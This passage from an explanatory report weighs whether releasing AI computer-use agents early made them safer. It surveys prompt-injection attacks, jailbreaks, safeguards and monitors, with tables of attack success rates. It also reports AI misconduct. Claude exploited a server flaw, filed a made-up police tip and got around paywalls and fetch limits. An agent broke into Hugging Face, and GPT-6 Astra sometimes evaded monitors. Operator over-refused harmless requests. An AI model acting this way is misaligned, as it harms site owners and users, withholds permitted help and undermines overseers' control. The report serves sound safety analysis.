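Jackson writes that Claude was "unable" to post on social media or interact with government sites, but Anthropic claimed only that it steered Claude away from these activities.

Anthropic also offered computer use to developers first. Amodei said this was one way of being careful, rather than giving consumers a model that could control their computers. The company advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks and run Claude in a dedicated virtual machine. It also told them to limit Claude's access to sensitive data, let it visit only the websites it needed, and have a person oversee sensitive tasks.

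These are sensible measures, and probably more effective than training alone, because a hijacked agent can't leak a password it was never given. But they worked only if developers followed them. The entry *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)* in the AI Agent Index, a public record of agents and their safeguards, lists no customer identity checks and no restrictions on use. For monitoring and shutting down the agent, it lists only the advice to use a virtual machine. It lists the other guardrails as "unknown", which seems a little harsh, since Anthropic had at least described its classifiers.

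### What the government institutes tested

Before Anthropic released the upgraded Claude, the US and UK AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models, examined its abilities in biology, hacking and software development and tried to get around its safeguards. According to their *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Claude was not far ahead of existing models at hacking. It solved 32.5% of the US institute's 40 challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35%. On the UK institute's apprentice-level challenges, it solved 36%, against 29% for the best comparison model.

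US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gave the model a command line, Python and commands for handling files when they tested it as an agent, but they list no screen or mouse. This was a reasonable way to check Anthropic's second premise. If computer use mainly helps a model apply existing skills, testers can learn most about the dangerous ones by letting the model work in the way that suits it best. But such tests could not show how Claude would respond to a malicious web page, which was the main new danger.

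The institutes also found that known jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, usually worked on Claude, as they did on other models. In their report, they warned against treating the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe to release. The joint testing was therefore evidence about Claude's abilities, and Anthropic alone decided to release the model.

### OpenAI's case for a small start

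OpenAI launched Operator on 23 January 2025 for Pro subscribers in the United States. *Introducing Operator* (2025) says the company was "starting small" to learn from users and improve the agent before offering it more widely. OpenAI calls this approach iterative deployment. Like Anthropic, OpenAI expected to learn things from real use that it couldn't learn beforehand.

OpenAI asked outside testers in twenty countries to attack Operator. Because the agent was connected to the real internet, OpenAI advised them against tasks that could do real harm, and some of them built mock websites and mailboxes instead. OpenAI acknowledged that their findings might not capture the worst real-world risks, and gave this as the reason for releasing Operator as a limited preview that it could monitor closely.

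OpenAI grouped the risks by whether they came from the user, the model or the website. The table shows the main safeguards and how they performed in OpenAI's own tests.

| Danger | Safeguard | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The user asks for something harmful | Training to refuse | Refused 97% of harmful agent tasks |
| The model makes a mistake | Asking the user before it sends, buys or deletes | Asked in 92% of the cases that needed it |
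| The model takes on a decision that is too risky | Training to decline, for example, bank transactions | Declined 94% |
| A website gives the model instructions | Training to ignore them | Fell for 23% of test attacks, down from 62% |
| A website gives the model instructions | A second model that pauses the task | Caught 76 of 77 attacks |

The 23% is less alarming than it looks because OpenAI had built that test from 31 attacks that had worked on earlier versions. OpenAI's staff reviewed the failures by hand and found only one of real concern, which the second model caught. The 77 attacks also came from OpenAI's own testing sessions, so the near-perfect result is weaker evidence about attacks nobody had thought of yet.

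The error figures are perhaps more useful to an ordinary user. Without safeguards, the model made 13 harmful errors on 100 typical tasks. Eight were easy to undo, and the other five included an email sent to the wrong person and a medication reminder set for the wrong date. OpenAI estimates that asking the user for confirmation reduced this risk by about 90%, since the user can catch an error before it takes effect.

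Operator also had a watch mode on email and some other sites, which paused the agent if the user stopped paying attention. When a site required a password or payment details, Operator asked the user to take over the browser and took no screenshots while the user was in control.

All this made Operator less useful. For example, a person who has to watch an agent read email could just read the email themselves. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) said that every task in the launch demonstrations was already easy without an agent. Operator also wrongly refused 45% of harmless requests in one of OpenAI's tests, compared with 10% for GPT-4o. OpenAI said it had deliberately made the first version especially cautious.

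Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about who should get the technology first. Amodei presented a release to developers as the careful choice. OpenAI started with consumers and waited until March 2025 to offer CUA to selected developers, because it thought developer access would bring further risks. Developers could change the model's basic instructions, run it on a real computer's operating system, and use it for spam or fraud on a larger scale.

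OpenAI's order seems safer in one important respect. Operator worked in a remote browser that OpenAI controlled, so every user got the confirmations and the monitor. Developers using Anthropic's beta could build something equally safe, but they could also skip most of the safety work.

### Why did Operator come later?

In early January 2025, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection had delayed OpenAI's agent. In *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*, Landymore relays the example of an agent that goes shopping, lands on a malicious site, and follows instructions there to log in to the user's email and steal credit card details. Some OpenAI employees were reportedly surprised by Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude, since Anthropic knew about the risk and had advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

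OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba openly criticised Anthropic, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024). He said Anthropic had released its agent without proper safeguards, and that OpenAI would have got "tons of hate" for doing the same.

These criticisms come from a competitor whose product was late, and they omit the classifiers and the training against prompt injection. But the criticism of how much Anthropic left to developers has some merit.

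It's also unclear how much of the three-month gap was due to safety. The Decoder cites a Bloomberg report from mid-November 2024 that OpenAI's leaders had told staff to expect a January launch. OpenAI did launch in January, so any delay over prompt injection probably came before November or was already part of the plan. The company may also have needed the time to improve the model. CUA did much better than Claude on OSWorld, so it was a more capable agent as well as one with stronger safeguards.

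### Commercial motives

Both companies also had commercial reasons to release, so a sceptic might call the safety argument convenient. Anthropic named Asana, Canva, DoorDash and three other companies that were already trying computer use. OpenAI also named DoorDash, along with Instacart, Uber and others, and told businesses that agents could bring them "higher rates of conversion", meaning that a larger share of visitors would buy something. The Information reports that OpenAI wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use ChatGPT Agent, Operator's successor, but fell short.

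Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. He said both companies were more focused on beating each other and their global competitors than on safety (Fortune, 2026).

Anthropic's commercial motive doesn't make its argument wrong or its premises less plausible. A more useful test is whether the company's safety reasoning ever leads it to delay a release. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for about six months because it wasn't sure how safe such a new technology was. That is some evidence of restraint, though it comes from the company's own chief executive.

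The decision to release computer use looks a little odd beside the delay of the first Claude. Anthropic held that model back partly because it was uncertain about safety, yet it treated the unsolved problems with computer use as a reason to release. Anthropic could answer that by 2024 it had a way of grading a model's most serious dangers, and that Claude's grade was still low. That answer works for catastrophic risks but is weaker for prompt injection, which the grades were not designed to measure.

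### Pressure on rivals

Early release can also push other companies to hurry. Axios described the launch of Operator as part of a race to get agents out. If every company releases early to learn, and each release makes the next company move faster, the low-stakes period gets shorter.

Anthropic's general answer is that it wants a "race to the top", in which its example makes other companies safer. Michael Gerstenhaber, a product lead at the company, told Fortune (2025) that sharing its safety standards was a way of "putting pressure on all the labs". The same article suggests that such openness could have the opposite effect, because competitors may see the bad publicity and disclose less.

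The events of 2024 don't clearly favour either view. By mid-November, OpenAI had planned its January release and Google was preparing an agent for the Chrome browser, reportedly for December. Such products take longer than three weeks to build, so Anthropic can't have started the race, though it may have sped it up. OpenAI then released Operator with more safeguards than Anthropic had used, perhaps partly because it expected harsher criticism, as Zaremba's remark suggests.

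In 2026, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport made a more radical objection, arguing that AI companies could stop developing agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools and lose almost none of their expected revenue. This challenges the assumption that powerful models will get computer use whatever any one company does. The usual reply is that someone else would build the agents. That seems likely, given how little extra training Claude needed, but it's a prediction about competitors, and each company can use it as an excuse. The agents Newport objects to are also rather different from the Claude of 2024, which Anthropic did not intend people to leave unattended.

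### Who bears the risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI both released their agents knowing they had no complete defence against prompt injection. The companies would learn from successful attacks, but the people whose email or bank accounts the attacks exposed would suffer most of the harm.

The companies can reply that they said so plainly, and that early users were mostly developers and enthusiasts who could judge the risk. Operator's confirmations and watch mode also gave users a chance to step in. But users could accept the risk only for themselves, and an agent can also affect people who never agreed to it, such as those whose messages are in a user's inbox or the owner of a website that the agent fills with spam.

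Starting on the problem early helps only if work can reduce it. Nolan (2025) reports that after more than a year of such releases across the industry, OpenAI said some attacks on AI browsers would probably never go away. According to The Decoder, OpenAI also said that firm guarantees would be "challenging" and advised users to keep agents logged out of their accounts where possible and to check confirmation requests carefully. Anthropic had told developers something similar in 2024.

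OpenAI is more hopeful. It thinks that continually finding attacks and responding quickly can greatly reduce the risk, though not eliminate it. After testers found new attacks before Operator's launch, OpenAI raised the share of attacks its monitoring model caught from 79% to 99% in one day. If such fixes keep working against real attackers, early practice is valuable even without a final solution.

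### Could closed trials have taught the same lessons?

That one-day improvement and the discovery of the 13 mistakes came before the public had access to Operator. Both companies had also identified prompt injection as a danger before they launched. They evidently learned a lot from closed trials, at little risk to anyone outside.

Testers on mock websites can't reproduce the variety of the real web, and they aren't professional thieves. US AISI and UK AISI, the government institutes, describe similar limits in their own work. They write that they had limited time, that real users would probably find more ways around the safeguards, and that monitoring a deployed model under realistic conditions would allow firmer conclusions.

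Anthropic's argument is a good reason for having people use the weak version of Claude before a strong one existed, but it doesn't explain why every developer needed access on the first day. OpenAI's preview of Operator was a compromise between closed trials and a general release, and the *ChatGPT agent system card* says that the later agent expands on controls from that preview. Anthropic could have done something similar by admitting a few hundred developers and checking how they had set up their machines.

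## Has early release made computer use safer?

If the argument for releasing computer use early is right, defences should improve before models become dangerous, and real-world use should teach developers things that closed tests would not. Claude now resists hostile instructions far better than it did in 2025. But most of the published improvement came later than the argument implied, and the developers attribute more of it to testing than to customer use.

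### The seven months

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 safeguards, in May 2025, seven months after the computer-use beta (Anthropic, *System Card*, 2025). Anthropic called the safeguards precautionary and provisional because it had not yet determined whether the model was dangerous enough to need them.

ASL-3 safeguards make it harder to steal a model or to get its help with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Anthropic therefore gained seven months before that kind of danger might have arrived, but prompt injection was a danger from the first day.

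Anthropic published its first figures for a browser agent in August 2025, three months after Opus 4, when it began piloting a Claude extension for Chrome. The figures were poor. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude for Chrome* states the second prediction, that internal testing can't reproduce the requests people make, the websites they visit or the malicious content they meet there. The company limited the pilot to 1,000 subscribers, a more careful start than the 2024 beta.

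Before the pilot, Anthropic ran 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios, with Claude acting without asking for confirmation. The attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time. In one of them, Claude deleted a user's emails. New safeguards lowered the rate to 11.2%. Attacks on the original computer-use feature, released ten months earlier, still succeeded more often than that.

Willison (2025) called 11.2% "still a catastrophic failure rate" and had trouble imagining when it would be a good idea to release such an agent without complete protection. Anthropic didn't recommend running the extension without confirmations and blocked some kinds of sites, including financial services.

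### Browser attacks from 2025 to 2026

In November 2025, Anthropic published test results that help separate the effect of the model from the effect of its safeguards. An automated attacker combined techniques already known to work and had 100 attempts in each test environment. Against Claude Sonnet 4 with the pilot's safeguards, 10.7% of attacks succeeded. Improved safeguards reduced this to 2.0% with no change to the model. Switching to the newer Opus 4.5 with the old safeguards reduced the rate only from 10.7% to 7.6%. Most of the gain that autumn therefore came from better safeguards.

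With both changes, the rate was 1.4%, and Anthropic opened the extension to everyone on its Max plan. The company said a rate of about 1% was still a meaningful risk and that prompt injection was "far from a solved problem".

The table gives the share of attack attempts that succeeded in Anthropic's browser tests.

| Reported | Model | Test | Without added safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
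| August 2025 | Claude for Chrome pilot | 123 cases | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025 | Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| July 2026 | Opus 4.8 | Red-teamers' attacks | 31.5% | 0.08% |
| July 2026 | Opus 5 | Red-teamers' attacks | 3.7% | 0% |
| August 2026 | Opus 4.5, with 2025 safeguards | Red-teamers' attacks | 17.6% | 16.7% |

The last row comes from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*. By the summer of 2026, the attack success rate on the original browser test had fallen to 0% for the newest models, even without safeguards, so Anthropic replaced the test with one that used stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. On the old test, the best safeguards of November 2025 had cut the success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%. On the new one, the same safeguards cut it only from 17.6% to 16.7%. Anthropic also changed its grading and let the model reason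 at more length, but those changes probably explain only a small part of the difference, and the stronger attacks explain the rest.

New models also did not always resist better than earlier ones. The later Opus 4.8 did worse than Opus 4.5 on what appears to be the same test.

The 0% result for Opus 5 covers 129 browser environments that the model had not seen in training, with ten attempts in each. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company chose environments where the model always saw the attack, and a program checked whether the attack had worked. The result also depends on a feature called auto mode, which scans what Claude is about to read for planted instructions and blocks dangerous actions before they run, so an attack has to get past both layers.

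The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* points out that the model's result of zero successful attacks holds only with auto mode on. Without any safeguards, at least one attack succeeded in 11 of the 129 environments. Auto mode made even more difference to Opus 4.8, where attacks succeeded in 81 environments without it and in one with it. Auto mode is a feature of Anthropic's own products, so a developer who builds an agent directly on the model can't assume the same protection.

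### Attacks on screen control

Control of a whole desktop is closer to what Anthropic released in 2024, and it took longer to improve. The test for it uses Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. Shade refines its attacks against the test scenarios themselves and gets 200 attempts at each. These are the results for Claude with extended thinking, meaning extra reasoning before it acts:

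| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios broken | Scenarios broken with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 17.8% | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 7.1% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| Opus 5 (July 2026) | 0.5% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |

The figures for Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat, which also reports that 200 attempts against the same model in a coding environment all failed. The percentages match 11 and 8 of 14 scenarios, so the test was probably much the same, though the attacker may have changed between February and July. Fifteen months after the beta, a persistent attacker could still take over Claude's screen control in most of the scenarios, but five months later an attacker succeeded in only one.

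### The Gray Swan comparison

Another test, which Gray Swan built with the British and American government institutes and several AI developers, can be used to compare companies. People competed to find attacks in 28 scenarios covering coding, tool use and screen control. An attack succeeded if it caused irreversible harm, such as stolen data or an unwanted payment. The testers kept 1,130 attacks that worked on several models, then measured how likely an attacker was to succeed within a given number of attempts.

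| Model | One attempt | Fifteen attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| Muse Spark | – | 16.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 20.8% |

Anthropic ran the Claude models without added safeguards and its rivals' models through their public services, which may have had safeguards. Any effect of this difference should have favoured the rivals.

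Attack success rates were much higher in an earlier Gray Swan test of Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, rising to 33.6% with ten attempts and 63% with 100. The attacks and scenarios differed between the tests, so the drop from 33.6% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 faced the same attacks, so comparing their results is a valid measure of progress.

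### Why a low rate is not immunity

Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 report that fixed sets of known attacks "can provide a false sense of security". The Gray Swan comparison uses a fixed set of attacks from a competition that targeted other models. A real attacker trying to hijack Opus 5 will look for attacks that work on it.

An average success rate also understates the risk from an attacker who finds a weak spot and targets only that. In the desktop test, attacks succeeded in 0.54% of 2,800 attempts, or about 15 times, and all of those successes were in one of the 14 scenarios. The success rate in that scenario was about 7.5%, or one attempt in 13.

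The same clustering shows up in the Gray Swan results. If each attempt on GPT-5.6 Sol had an independent 3.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in fifteen would be

1 − (1 − 0.031)¹⁵ ≈ 0.38,

or 38%. The measured figure was 20.0%, presumably because some scenarios break repeatedly and others hardly ever do.

Zero successful attacks in 129 environments doesn't rule out some successes in use. The environments aren't a random sample of what users meet, because attackers choose what users meet. Even if they were, an attack success rate of 2.3% per environment would produce no successes about one time in twenty. On Anthropic's current browser test, 0.3% of attacks on another model, Claude Fable 5, succeeded despite the safeguards. Anthropic checked those successes by hand and says they were all in low-severity scenarios.

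Scale also matters, because one malicious page can attack every agent that reads it. If 100,000 agents read such a page and 0.2% followed its instructions, the attacker would have 200 victims.

A company's own test results may not carry over to other products or settings. In September 2026, *Claude Code can be hijacked by a web page* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a researcher had made Anthropic's coding agent run an attacker's code in up to 80% of tries, and that Anthropic considered the agent to be working as designed.

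OpenAI has published less detail about its latest model, GPT-6 Astra. The company's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol, but gives no attack success rate.

### Mistakes and misuse

An agent can do harm without an attacker, by deleting the wrong files or buying something nobody asked for. In September 2026, OpenAI reported scores on an internal test for this kind of harm, where lower scores are better.

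| Model | Score | With AutoReview |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% |

OpenAI designed and ran the test, and its own model did best. The tasks were "adversarially selected to elicit misbehavior", so GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 22.0% doesn't mean that it misbehaves on one ordinary task in five. If OpenAI picked tasks that its own earlier models had failed, those models' scores would look worse than they should, and its engineers would have known exactly which faults to fix in GPT-6 Astra.

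OpenAI used the same simple harness for every model in the first column and left out protections that its customers normally get. These include AutoReview, which checks an agent's actions and can deny them, and a rule that the agent must ask for confirmation before certain steps. With AutoReview, GPT-5.6 Sol's score fell by about four fifths.

Anthropic's models also improved on this test, where lower scores are better. Fable 5.1's score was about half of Fable 5's. Anthropic presumably had no access to OpenAI's internal tasks, so its result is better evidence of a general improvement than OpenAI's result for its own model.

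However, one of OpenAI's defences has weakened. The company monitors its agents partly by reading their written reasoning, and it found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded.

Claude's refusal of deliberate misuse improved late, with Opus 5. On Anthropic's test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks, in areas such as surveillance and large-scale abuse, Sonnet 4.6 refused 84.8%, the later Opus 4.8 refused 81.7%, and Opus 5 refused 93.8%. The 2024 Claude was too clumsy to be used for large-scale abuse, but newer models aren't, so preventing it depends more on refusals and monitoring.

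### Claude on real websites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and the company's own internal use. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies in the United States. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four kinds of action:

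- using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form when it should not have;
- getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee;
- using link-shortening services to get around limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

The form was a made-up tip to the police, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less serious than the break-ins it had disclosed that summer, which happened during cybersecurity tests. Even so, it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations, as *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) also reports.

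None of the four requires a mouse or a screenshot. A model does three of them with commands or a fetch tool. The fourth is submitting a form, which a person would fill in on a screen but a program can submit without displaying it. The report is therefore weak evidence about screen control in particular.

It is better evidence of how Claude treats a restriction that blocks a task, which matters just as much when Claude controls a browser. Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 before release had found similar behaviour. An early version guessed passwords after it was accidentally logged out of a service. Fewer than 0.01% of the outputs Anthropic monitored included attempts to get around network restrictions or safety classifiers. Сизов (2026) adds in the Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* that Anthropic does not yet consider its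 alignment training sufficient for skills such as search and computer use.

The October cases also weaken an argument for keeping agents in the laboratory longer. Laboratory trials protect outsiders only if the agents cannot reach them, and these evaluations had access to the live internet. The police received a false tip from a model that no customer was using at the time.

### Would the defences have improved anyway?

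Nobody can rerun the past two years without the 2024 release. The developers do describe where many of their improvements came from:

| Improvement | Source that the developer names |
|---|---|
| Training Claude to resist prompt injection (2025) | Attacks planted in simulated web pages |
| Anthropic's library of attacks for training | Automated attackers, outside red-teamers and real-world monitoring |
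| Anthropic's stronger browser test (2026) | Professional red-teamers |
| OpenAI's test of difficult requests | Real use and red-teamers |
| OpenAI's test of whether agents exceed their task | The Hugging Face incident |

OpenAI wrote the test in the last row after an accident in July 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. The test measures whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. Anthropic also responded to problems in testing. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new classifier that blocks a model's attempt to break out of a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person.

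Two rows of the table list real use, and both also list red-teamers. Anthropic credited its large improvement of November 2025, which came after three months of the Chrome pilot, to training on simulated pages, better classifiers and expert red-teaming. It named no lessons from the pilot's 1,000 users. They may have contributed to the classifiers, since Anthropic had said it would use the pilot to refine them, but the company gave the experts most of the credit.

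Comparisons between models also suggest that time in public use isn't enough. OpenAI has had a computer-use agent on the market since January 2025, yet an attacker with fifteen attempts was ten times as likely to succeed against GPT-5.6 Sol as against Opus 5, and Sol had barely improved on GPT-5.5. Anthropic's own models also differed widely. Without safeguards, 0.9% of the red-teamers' browser attacks succeeded against Sonnet 5, compared with 29.7% against Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards against misuse. Anthropic had the same two years of experience to draw on for both models, so decisions about how to train each one must account for much of that difference.

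Release may have helped less directly, by giving Anthropic a commercial reason to fix the problem. The company expanded access to the Chrome extension from 1,000 users to one subscription plan and then to every paid plan, each time citing better defences as the reason it could do so. A laboratory project without customers waiting might have received less money and attention. This plausible benefit supports a staged release like Anthropic's in 2025 more than the open beta of 2024.

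Public agents also attract attackers. Some of the attacks that Anthropic finds through real-world monitoring probably exist only because there are now agents worth attacking, so Anthropic is partly learning to deal with problems that release created. But if rival companies were going to release agents anyway, those attackers would have appeared whatever Anthropic did.

Better defences haven't necessarily made users safer, because the companies have used them to give agents more freedom. In the 2025 pilot, Claude asked before high-risk actions unless the user chose otherwise. In the 2026 general release, it approves by default any action its classifier judges safe, and many more people can use it. Total harm could rise even as a smaller share of attacks succeeds.

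The evidence supports the first prediction only in part. Defences were still weak when Anthropic first applied ASL-3 safeguards, and became strong on its own tests more than a year later. The second prediction is harder to judge, because Anthropic says that some of the attacks in its library came from real-world monitoring, but not how many. The number of these attacks that red-teamers had not already found would show how much Anthropic learned from the public release.
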